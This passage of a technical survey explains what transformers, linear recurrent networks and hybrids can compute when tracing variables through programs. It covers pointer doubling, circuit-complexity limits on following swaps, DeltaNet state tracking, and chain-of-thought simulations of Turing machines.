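Pointers also suit language models, which can attend only to earlier text. When a model processes `a8 = a6`, it cannot yet mark the instruction as relevant, because that depends on later lines. But the source of a value depends only on earlier lines, so the model can trace every variable to its source as it processes the program, then select the one it needs when the question arrives.

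### How many layers the search needs

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved how depth grows for a task of this kind, which they call k-hop induction heads. One hop goes from a token to the token right after its most recent earlier occurrence. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" that followed the previous "a". A second hop, from that "b", leads to the "c" that followed the previous "b", so the two-hop answer is "c".

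Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer that finds the k-hop answer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down). Each layer has one attention head, and the vectors do not get longer as the input grows. The first layer tells each position which token precedes it, the second finds the first hop, and each later layer doubles the number of hops, so eight hops take five layers. When k is not a power of two, the network keeps an extra pointer and advances it only at the doublings that match the 1s in k's binary form, so it covers six hops as two plus four.

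The construction allows arbitrarily complicated calculations at each position and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. It therefore measures how many rounds of communication between positions the task needs, but not how large the feed-forward layers would have to be.

Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that far fewer layers would not be enough. They compare a transformer to a group of computers that each store a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. According to a well-known conjecture, such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. The computers can imitate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds and can turn the ring problem into a k-hop problem. A transformer that solved k-hop in far fewer than log k layers would therefore disprove the conjecture.

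This lower bound applies when k grows as a power of the input length, no faster than its square root, and the network's total width (vector length times number of heads) grows more slowly than k. Without the width limit, a network could collect the entire input at one position and would not need to hop.

Recurrent networks, which read the input one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward, cannot use the doubling trick in the same way. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on the conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a memory that, for a given k, grows in proportion to the length of the input.

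They then trained transformers on strings of 100 tokens over a four-letter alphabet, with k from 0 to 16. Networks with four layers did well up to k = 4, those with five layers up to k = 8, and those with six layers on every k. Each extra layer doubled the largest k the networks could handle, as the construction predicts. The attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate pointers in the proof. So training can find pointer doubling, at least when the network is trained only on this task at a fixed length.

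### Instructions with two inputs

Copies form simple chains, but `a0 -= a2` reads two variables and needs two pointers. Going back two steps may take four pointers, and going back three may take eight. A position's fixed-size vector soon runs out of room to store them.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) avoids this by giving each pair of points its own token. The paper's transformer decides whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. A path of at most eight arrows exists from i to j if some midpoint k can be reached from i in at most four arrows, and j can be reached from k in at most four. Once the network has found all connections of up to four arrows, it can find those of up to eight by trying every midpoint.

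For a graph with n points, the input contains n² tokens that state which arrows exist, followed by n³ blank padding tokens. Each padding token handles one combination of start, midpoint and end. One layer checks both halves of the path at each padding token, and a second layer lets each pair look for a midpoint that worked. The same two layers run again for each doubling. With 17 preparatory layers and one to read off the answer, the total is

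18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets now mean rounding up. The table the network ends up with covers every pair, so one further read per instruction would be enough to mark a complete slice.

The ten-line program has 20 points, one for each instruction and starting value, so this construction would use 28 layers and 8,000 padding tokens. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, which takes about 2.1 million padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points and call such limits "practically unbounded". But a graph of that size would need about 10²⁸ padding tokens, so input length becomes prohibitive long before depth does.

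The construction also differs from a language model in its input and attention. It receives the graph as a ready-made table, whereas a model that reads code has to work out the arrows first. Some of its heads attend forward in the text, from the pairs to the padding tokens that come after them, and it uses hard attention that averages over ties.

Both constructions need more layers for longer chains, but the number of layers grows only logarithmically with chain length. Under standard conjectures, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path exists. A fixed number of layers can still be enough for every program below some length.

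A network that finds a slice must also execute it. If the slice is a chain of copies, the answer is just the source's value, but additions and subtractions require arithmetic. In principle, doubling can help here too. Each copy, addition or subtraction multiplies the list of variables by a matrix, and a network can multiply these matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal show that logarithmic depth is enough if the matrices come from a fixed set, such as Boolean matrices of a given size. They leave open whether it is enough for integer matrices, whose entries can grow. For example, repeating `a0 += a0` ten times multiplies a0 by 1,024.

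Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five objects, which is a form of state tracking. For each depth, they took the best network and measured how far into a sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. This is close to the theoretical requirement in their proofs, which use four layers per doubling if each layer has its own weights and eight if the network repeats a shared block.

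Training that finds the search on one task may not find it on every graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which transformers had more trouble learning to search as the graphs got larger.

### What a network learned from short programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs that resemble the chain of copies. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for one variable. An assignment gives a variable either a digit or the value of another variable, as in:

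`b = 8; q = b; z = q`

To answer a query for z, the network has to trace back through three assignments to reach the 8. The programs in the training set required one to four such steps, in equal proportions. They also contained distractors, chains that are unrelated to the requested variable or branch off from its chain. In early trials with simpler programs, networks had found shortcuts, such as choosing the digit at the start of the longest chain, so Wu and colleagues generated programs with several long chains.

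The network has 12 layers and 37.8 million weights. It started from random weights and trained only on 450,000 programs. It eventually got more than 99.9% of test programs right.

It reached that accuracy in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%, close to chance. The network then jumped to 56% by favouring digits on the first two lines, a shortcut that often works because long chains tend to start early in the program. Accuracy stayed near that level for thousands of steps, then jumped to 99% as the network began to trace the assignments. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

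To find out how the trained network does this, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied a vector from the first program's run into the same place in the second program's run and checked whether the answer changed to the first program's digit. If it did, that vector was carrying the digit at that stage.

When the answer was not on the first two lines, the digit moved along the chain from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. A few attention heads in the last layers then moved it to the end of the program. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses some components instead of learning each step separately.

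Wu and colleagues also identified separate parts of the vectors for digits and for variable names. Swapping only the digit part changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between the vectors and the program, because the swaps changed the output.

The network does not seem to keep a table of all variables in one place. Simple classifiers applied to the vector at the end of each line recovered the complete state less than 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the query comes last, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors on the assignment lines are the same whichever variable the query names. The network therefore cannot single out the relevant chain while it processes those lines. Instead,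 each line may hold information about its own variable, and the network may use the query to select among them at the end. It would then be tracing values forwards rather than computing a backward slice.

The model kept the earlier shortcut after it learned this method. If the answer is on the first line, the digit still goes almost directly to the end of the program in the first layers. The shortcut depends on the length of the programs in training. When Wu and colleagues varied the length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, but it stayed high when the answer was further down. This weakness did not show in the near-perfect score on ordinary test programs.

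The network also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines, although the chains in training had at most four. If each of the layers from 6 to 9 advanced the digit by only one step, the network could not cover 13, so it may have learned something like pointer doubling. The experiments do not settle this, because even on four-step programs the swaps could not trace the digit past the second assignment in the chain. Long chains may also be easier to guess. If the test programs kept the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines, so there are at most three wrong digits to choose from.

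## What a single pass of fixed depth cannot compute

Pointer doubling follows longer chains by using more layers, but a trained transformer has the same number of layers for every input. Theorists study what such a network cannot compute in one pass by translating it into a Boolean circuit and applying known results about circuits. These results imply that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer can follow swaps among five variables in programs of every length, even though such code is very simple.

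### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of bits and passes them through gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited hardware.

A TC0 circuit has constant depth, but its size can grow polynomially with the number of inputs n, and each gate can read any number of bits. Besides majority gates, it can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. An NC1 circuit can have depth that grows with log n, but each gate reads only two bits.

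A threshold circuit can compute parity in very few steps. An NC1 circuit finds the parity of n bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on for log₂ n rounds. A TC0 circuit instead has one gate Tₖ for each k from 1 to n, which outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. The alternating sum T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even, and one more threshold gate can test it. For the input 1011, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. This works because parity depends only on the number of 1s, not their order.

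### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. In their model, the vector at each position has c log₂ n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant, so it can take only n^c values. That is few enough for a circuit to store a table with an entry for each one. An AND gate recognises each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit combines the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, the table has depth 3, whatever function it stores.

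The circuit reproduces one layer of the transformer in five steps:

1. Score every pair of positions at the same time, using tables (depth 3).
2. For each position, add up its n scores to get the total that softmax divides by (depth a, the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers).
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply by the value, using tables (depth 3).
4. Add up the n weighted values (depth a).
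5. Apply the feed-forward layer, using a table (depth 3).

That makes 9 + 2a per layer. Three more levels turn the tokens and their positions into vectors, so the whole circuit for a transformer with L layers has depth

3 + (9 + 2a)L

The input length n does not appear in this formula, so a longer text makes the circuit bigger without increasing its depth.

Only the two additions need threshold gates. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits built only from AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute the majority of n bits, so they could not average over a long text as attention does.

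Because the tables can store any function, the proof allows any rule for scoring pairs of positions and any calculation in the feed-forward layer. Real transformers are much less flexible, so they might solve only some of the problems in TC0.

Each input length n needs its own circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a single Turing machine can write out the circuit for any n using memory proportional to log n, so the circuits cannot have arbitrary answers built in.

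Higher precision does not avoid the limit either. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. Real networks are more restricted than those in the proof because they use a fixed number of bits per number. But the proof covers only a single pass, so it no longer applies once a model can read tokens it has generated.

### Following swaps

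Membership in TC0 matters for code only if some programming task lies outside that class. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, argue that state tracking does. One of their examples is Python code that exchanges entries in a list. The same thing with five variables looks like this:

`a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4`
`a, b = b, a`
`b, c = c, b`

At the end, a is 1. If the two swaps happened in the opposite order, a would be 2. So counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine a, although counting worked for parity.

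Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the five values, and the program's result is the combined effect of all the swaps. The difficulty of combining a long sequence of permutations depends on which ones can occur. If they form what algebraists call a solvable group, the problem breaks down into a fixed number of counting problems, which TC0 circuits can solve. Permutations of up to four objects always form a solvable group, but the group of all permutations of five objects is not solvable.

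David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. This means it belongs to NC1 and a very simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it, so if a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Barrington's proof turns logic into permutations. Take two ways of moving five objects around a cycle:

α: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1

β: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

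To compute "x and y", apply α if x is true, then β if y is true, then undo α if x is true, then undo β if y is true. If x is false, only β and its reverse can occur, and they cancel. If y is false, α and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both are true, the moves do not cancel, and their combined effect is

1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1

This is another cycle through all five objects, so it can replace α or β in a larger formula once the objects are renumbered. Applying α if x is true, and then applying the inverse of α whether or not x is true, computes "not x". The objects end up where they started if x is true and in new positions if x is false.

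Each "and" makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a sequence of about n² permutations, which is still manageable. The method fails with four objects because the moves always cancel after at most three levels of nesting.

The same difficulty appears outside code. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that following chess moves is NC1-complete if the notation gives only the starting and target squares. Standard notation also identifies the piece, which may make the task easier. The wording of a task can thus change its difficulty class even when it describes the same events.

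### Five variables or six

Copies such as `x = y` are simpler instructions than swaps, and they can cause the same problem. The difficulty of a program made entirely of copies depends on how many variables it has.

With six variables, five can hold values and the sixth, t, can serve as a spare. Exchanging a and b takes three copies:

`t = a; a = b; b = t`

Any rearrangement of five values takes at most four swaps, or twelve copies if a sixth variable serves as temporary storage. A sequence of permutations can therefore be written as a copy-only program at most twelve times as long, so predicting the results of such programs is at least as hard as combining the permutations. The task is also in NC1, because the six variables can end up holding the starting values in only 6⁶ = 46,656 ways, and an NC1 circuit can combine these mappings in pairs. Predicting the result of copy-only programs with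 six variables is therefore NC1-complete.

A program with five variables has no spare variable at the start. The first copy from one variable to another overwrites one of the five values, leaving at most four different values. The program can then rearrange those four using the free variable, but permutations of four objects form a solvable group.

Two older theorems complete the argument. John Howie showed in 1966 that copies can produce every mapping among the variables that loses at least one value. With five variables, the permutation groups among these mappings act on at most four values, so they are all solvable. Barrington and Denis Thérien showed in 1988 that constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number can combine such mappings when all the groups involved are solvable. Threshold gates can do the same counting, so the five-variable task is in TC0. Adding a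 sixth variable makes it NC1-complete.

The straight-line programs of La Malfa and colleagues include both copies and arithmetic. When such programs can use six variables, predicting their results at every length is at least as hard as doing so for programs that only copy.

These statements are about the hardest programs, and most copy-only programs are much easier. If each line copies one randomly chosen variable to another, it takes 25 lines on average for all six variables to hold the same value, and later copies change nothing. A test made of long random copy-only programs would mostly measure whether a model can follow the first few dozen lines.

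### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network seems better suited to following swaps, because it can store the current arrangement in its state. The drawback is that a classical recurrent network has to finish each step before it starts the next, which makes training slow. Linear recurrent networks avoid this by restricting the update to

new state = A × old state + b

where A is a matrix and b a vector. A computer can multiply many such matrices together in pairs, so it does not have to process the tokens strictly in order.

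Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two designs of this kind, S4 and Mamba, are still confined to TC0. S4 uses the same matrix A at every token. Mamba's matrix can change between tokens, but it is diagonal, so it only rescales each entry of the state separately. Both therefore have the same limit on swaps as transformers.

To see whether this shows up in practice, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained networks to combine elements of three groups. All three groups have 60 elements, but their structures differ:

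| Group | Does order matter? | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | no | yes |
| A₄ × ℤ₅ | yes | yes |
| A₅, the even permutations of five objects | yes | no |

A classical recurrent network needed only one layer to reach 90% accuracy at every sequence length tested. So did a linear recurrent network whose matrix could be any function of the current token. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, for both A₅ and A₄ × ℤ₅.

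The theory predicts the result for A₅ but does not explain the result for A₄ × ℤ₅, because TC0 circuits can solve that task at constant depth. Either transformers cannot express the constant-depth solution, or training does not find it. The same could be true of A₅, so an experiment in which the required depth grows with input length does not by itself confirm the complexity argument.

DeltaNet, the design that Qwenputer uses as memory, can get past this limit with a small change. Each update multiplies the state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and k is the key, and then adds new content. Suppose two entries of the state hold 5 and 8, and the key is (1, −1)/√2. The multiplication replaces both entries with their average, 6.5, when β = 1, and swaps them when β = 2. Ordinary DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it cannot swap them in one update. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues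 proposed letting β go up to 2, which allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue. A single layer can then apply one swap after another for as long as the program continues.

Every recurrent network's compact state limits its recall. If an array has more bits than the state can hold, two different arrays must leave the network in the same state, and its output will be wrong for at least one later question about them. The proof only requires counting and doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. A transformer doesn't have this limit because it can attend to the array itself.

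### Combining both kinds of layer

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, studied networks that contain both attention and DeltaNet layers. They wrote three kinds of short Python context that end in an `assert` statement with a missing value:

- State tracking: the program swaps values among five variables and then asks for one of them.
- Recall: the program stores a list of bits and asks for the entry at a given index.
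- State-based recall: the program swaps five indices among variables, then uses one of the variables to look up a bit.

The paper's sample line, `a, c = c, e`, loses the old value of `a`, but the formal definition uses swaps.

State-based recall requires both tracking state and retrieving a stored value. A hybrid can use DeltaNet to find which index ends up in the variable, then attention to fetch the bit. It can also use attention to fetch all five bits first, then DeltaNet to swap them. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that either order works, and that neither transformers (assuming TC0 ≠ NC1) nor recurrent networks alone can solve the task at every length.

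They then trained small networks on all three tasks. On state tracking, accuracy fell quickly for the transformer as the number of swaps grew, while the hybrid and the DeltaNet network stayed nearly perfect. Without the negative eigenvalue, which requires β above 1, the DeltaNet network got only 21% right after 64 updates and 22% after 128, about as good as guessing among five values.

The pattern reversed for recall. The transformer and the hybrid were almost always right, but the DeltaNet network fell to 83% with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. The counting argument cannot explain these errors, since 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers. The network had enough room but did not learn to use it well. On state-based recall, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed close to perfect, while the hybrid without them was right 57% of the time at the longest setting.

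Hybrids gain more computational power if the input also contains blank padding tokens. With enough padding, transformers that use averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Merrill, Li and colleagues show that padded hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of any logical formula. Their proof follows Barrington's argument, using attention to translate the problem into a sequence of swaps and DeltaNet to carry them out.

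The benefit for real code is less clear. Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained Olmo Hybrid 7B, a language model in which three out of four layers are DeltaNet, and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a similar transformer. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On coding benchmarks, the hybrid scored 17.1 and the transformer 19.6 after the main phase of training, then 32.9 and 32.1 after the next phase. On a separate set of programming problems, they scored 17.7 and 17.8. These benchmarks test writing programs, so they are weak evidence about tracing them, but they show no large advantage from better state tracking.

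### Swaps in interpreter transcripts

The group experiments gave networks the correct state at every position, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) moved the task closer to ordinary training with generated transcripts of interactive Python sessions that rearrange five variables and occasionally print some of them. The network has to learn the hidden state from the values that are printed.

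When fine-tuned on transcripts of 64 commands, the small pretrained transformer Qwen3-0.6B learned simple swaps if prints were frequent, but its accuracy dropped as prints became rarer. It never learned the version in which one command could rearrange all the variables.

Siems and colleagues then trained networks with 280 million parameters from scratch on transcripts of 8 to 64 commands, with up to eight commands between prints. They tested them on 128 commands with a print every 16. Only DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. The tracking took place mostly in a single head in layer 12, which kept β close to 2. Capping β at 1 in that head made the network much less accurate, but capping it in any other head had no effect.

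This success depends on seeing exactly what each command does. In a line such as

`if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`

the reader of the program cannot tell whether the swap happened. A similar uncertainty arises if a model skips over an expensive loop without working out its result. The network then has to keep a probability for each possible state. When the program prints a value, the network should discard the states that conflict with it and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

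A linear network has difficulty with the rescaling, because dividing by a total is not linear. It can postpone the division until the output, but the stored numbers keep shrinking in the meantime. If every print rules out half of the remaining probability, the total halves each time. After about 150 prints, a 32-bit number rounds to zero and the information is lost. A classical recurrent network can avoid this by rescaling at each step.

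Siems and colleagues analysed two ways of storing the probabilities. If the network keeps one number for every possible arrangement, repeated partial prints always cause this decay. If it keeps one number for each combination of variable and value, the numbers stay stable as long as the prints regularly cover every variable, but some sequences of prints still make them vanish. The analysis does not prove that every linear network must fail, since other representations might exist. It also does not apply to programs in which every step is visible and certain.

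### Which of the limits are proved

The theorems about what fixed networks cannot do rest on different assumptions:

| Task, for inputs of every length | Network that cannot do it | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Follow swaps of five values | Transformer, S4 or Mamba with fixed depth and logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solve systems of linear equations | Transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time |
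| Look up any entry of an array | Recurrent network whose state grows more slowly than the array | None |
| Follow k hops | Transformer of limited width with far fewer than log k layers | The conjecture about telling one ring from two |

Papers sometimes omit the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. *M²RNN* (2026) describes program evaluation as "strictly outside" what transformers can express, although this has been proved only under that assumption. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal are more careful and note that nobody has proved any polynomial-time problem to be outside TC0.

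A widely held conjecture can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI released a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. A stronger version of the hypothesis was refuted at the same time. Theorists had used that version to argue that computing attention takes time roughly proportional to the square of the text's length, and those arguments no longer hold. Their conclusions could still be true, because the failure of a hypothesis does not make everything derived from it false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

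The limit on swaps depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Merrill, Li and colleagues list TC0 ≠ NC1 as an unproved conjecture, and it still appears to be open in December 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. His *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), published a day later, reports further lower bounds. None of these related results separates TC0 from NC1. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, so the status of TC0 ≠ NC1 could change quickly too.

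### Why the limit has no particular length

Even if TC0 ≠ NC1 were proved, we would still not know how many swaps a given model can follow. The proof would show only that each transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision must fail on some input, which could be a hundred lines long or a hundred billion. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about their theorem, and add that transformers might solve these problems easily when the input is short.

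Pointer doubling illustrates how long a sequence a fixed number of layers can process. Suppose each position starts with one permutation of five objects. In each layer, every position combines its result so far with the result from an earlier position, which is one place back in the first layer, two in the second, then four, then eight. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the feed-forward layer needs one unit for each of the 120² = 14,400 pairs of permutations, which is a realistic width for a language model.

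With hard attention and enough precision to find the right positions, 17 such layers can combine 2¹⁷ = 131,072 permutations without error. The theorem still holds for this network, because a program with 131,073 swaps is too long for the method, but programs of ordinary size stay below that limit.

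## What writing out the steps adds, and what it costs

If TC0 ≠ NC1, a fixed stack of layers fails once a program has enough swaps. A network that writes tokens before answering can start each pass from the result of the previous one. It can track swaps among five variables by writing the current arrangement after each swap, so each pass applies only one swap, however long the program is. A network can carry out any computation this way by writing down each step of a Turing machine. The proofs differ in how many tokens, how much context and how much numerical precision they require.

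### A Turing machine written as tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, represent each step of a Turing machine as one token. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. No token contains the tape, so the network has to work out which cell the head is on and what it contains from the input and the earlier tokens.

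Take a machine that inverts bits. In its first state, "flip", it replaces 0 with 1 or 1 with 0 and moves right. When it reaches a blank cell, it moves left and changes to the state "back", which returns it to the start. On the input 10, with the head on cell 1, the first three steps are:

| Step | Moves so far | Head position | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 (from the input) | flip, 0, right |
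| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0 (from the input) | flip, 1, right |
| 3 | +1 +1 | 3 | blank | back, blank, left |

After step 3 the moves add up to 1, so the head is on cell 2 again. The input has a 0 there, but the token from step 2 shows that the machine has since written a 1, so step 4 must read 1.

The network produces each token in three stages:

1. Find the head. As in Tzamos's interpreter, an attention head averages all the earlier moves. The result is the head's position divided by the number of tokens.
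2. Read the cell. Another head finds the latest token that wrote to that position. If there is none, the network takes the symbol from the input, or a blank if the position lies beyond it.
3. Apply the machine's table. A feed-forward layer looks up the state and symbol and outputs the next token.

Bates's software uses this order of priority. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the input on a separate read-only tape, but the principle is the same.

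In the second stage, the network cannot compare these averages directly, because position 2 appears as 2/4 at token 4 and as 2/8 at token 8. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. At token i, the network forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) for position x and normalises it. The i cancels, so position 2 always becomes (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and smaller otherwise.

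The score between positions 2 and 3 is 0.99, but the score between positions 1,000 and 1,001 is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. The method therefore needs hard attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of the running time. It also differs from standard transformers in two smaller ways. A token cannot attend to itself, and a layer can normalise part of a vector instead of the whole.

### How many steps are enough

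A transformer can do in t tokens whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. A Turing machine can also carry out the transformer's arithmetic. For an input of n tokens, it has to reproduce n + t passes, each of which looks at up to n + t tokens, so the work grows roughly as (n + t)². If t is polynomial in n, so is the work. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

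Shorter chains are useful too. Steps proportional to n are enough to simulate any finite automaton, including one that follows swaps. About n² steps are enough to decide whether a directed graph contains a path between two points.

A chain that grows only as log n adds very little. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A chain of log₂ n binary tokens has only n possible contents. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have written, so the depth stays constant.

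Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine permutations of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers at random. Writing out the steps raised accuracy greatly, even in networks with few layers.

The extra training information that the steps provide does not account for the whole gain from writing them out. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results in a single pass, without reading them back. On permutations and two other tasks that seem to require serial work, these networks did worse than those that could use their own steps, especially when they had few layers.

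### Circuits, one gate per token

The main theorem of Li and colleagues is about Boolean circuits instead of Turing machines. With T intermediate tokens, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, with each token recording the output of one gate.

For the circuit "(not x₁) and x₂" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network first writes 1, the value of "not x₁". On the next pass it reads that 1 and x₂, and writes 1, the value of the whole circuit. The encoding of each position contains the type of the next gate and the index numbers of its inputs. Once a gate's value is in the text, later passes can use it as an input, so the depth of the circuit no longer matters.

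The content of the tokens matters. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write a row of dots instead of its reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues use their theorem to explain this finding. Dots take up as much text as real steps, but they do not pass on any intermediate results.

This construction needs only a fixed number of bits per value. However, the position encodings store the circuit, and inputs of different lengths can need different circuits. The theorem therefore describes a family of networks rather than one network that works at every length.

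### From unlimited precision to a fixed number of bits

In 2019, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló published the first proof that transformers are Turing-complete. As Bates describes their construction, a one-layer encoder reads the input and a three-layer decoder simulates a Turing machine, using hard attention and fractions of arbitrary precision. The position encodings contain i, 1/i and 1/i² for position i. Merrill and Sabharwal's version needs neither an encoder nor position encodings.

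The network that Bates implements, from a 2021 paper by Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma, writes positions in binary, which avoids fractions. To find the latest write to a cell, it works out the step number of that write one binary digit at a time, using one attention layer per digit. The precision stays fixed, but a longer computation needs more layers and longer vectors.

Li and Wang keep the precision and the number of parameters fixed by simulating a Post machine, which uses a queue instead of a tape. At each step, the machine removes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back. To invert the bits of 10, it removes the 1 and adds a 0, then removes the 0 and adds a 1, which leaves 01.

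A sliding context window works the same way, because each new token enters at one end as the oldest drops out at the other. The network has one layer with one attention head, which always reads the oldest token in the window. The head never searches for an address, so it does not need precise numbers.

That head never needs to average several tokens either. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the general result that, with unlimited steps, even a transformer with unique hard attention can recognise every language that a Turing machine can.

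A queue only moves forward, so the machine has to cycle through all s cells of its memory to go back one cell. A computation of t steps can therefore take about t × s tokens, or a billion tokens for a million steps with a thousand cells.

Six months later, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduced this overhead by using many queues of different lengths. Short queues hold the cells near the head, and long ones hold the cells further away. The network moves blocks of symbols between them only when a short queue fills up or runs empty, so the slow transfers are rare.

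Simulating one step of a machine with k tapes and s cells takes about s^(6k/K) tokens, where K is the network's number of heads times its number of layers. With two tapes and a million cells, that is 1,000 tokens for K = 24 but about 4 for K = 120, apart from a constant factor. Li and Wang put K at around 1,000 to 10,000 for modern language models. Each head reads a single token at a fixed distance, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text.

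### Replacing hard attention with softmax

Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and Wang all assume hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses softmax attention instead, with a transformer that counts tokens rather than looking up addresses. The transformer simulates a counter machine, which stores a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

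Each token names the rule that the machine has just applied. To find the value of a counter, the network counts how often each rule occurs in the text and adds up the changes those rules make to the counter. In one example, the machine checks whether a string contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 from their count. With four a's, the counter goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and the machine accepts. With three, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and the machine rejects.

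Counting does not capture order well. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without information about relative positions, programs in the counting language behind their construction cannot recognise palindromes, however many steps they write. If they could, a finite automaton whose size grew only polynomially with n could recognise all palindromes of up to n letters. But an automaton that checks palindromes of 2m bits must store the first m bits, which requires 2ᵐ states. Without position information, the method is still Turing-complete for inputs where only the number of each letter matters.

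Adding a term for relative position to the attention scores makes the network Turing-complete for all inputs. But before the simulation begins, the network must pad the text with dummy tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. For an input of 40 letters, this takes more than two trillion tokens.

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on tasks such as recognising prime numbers in binary. With relative positions, the networks were always right on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. Without relative positions, their accuracy on inputs longer than the training ones was at most 0.4%.

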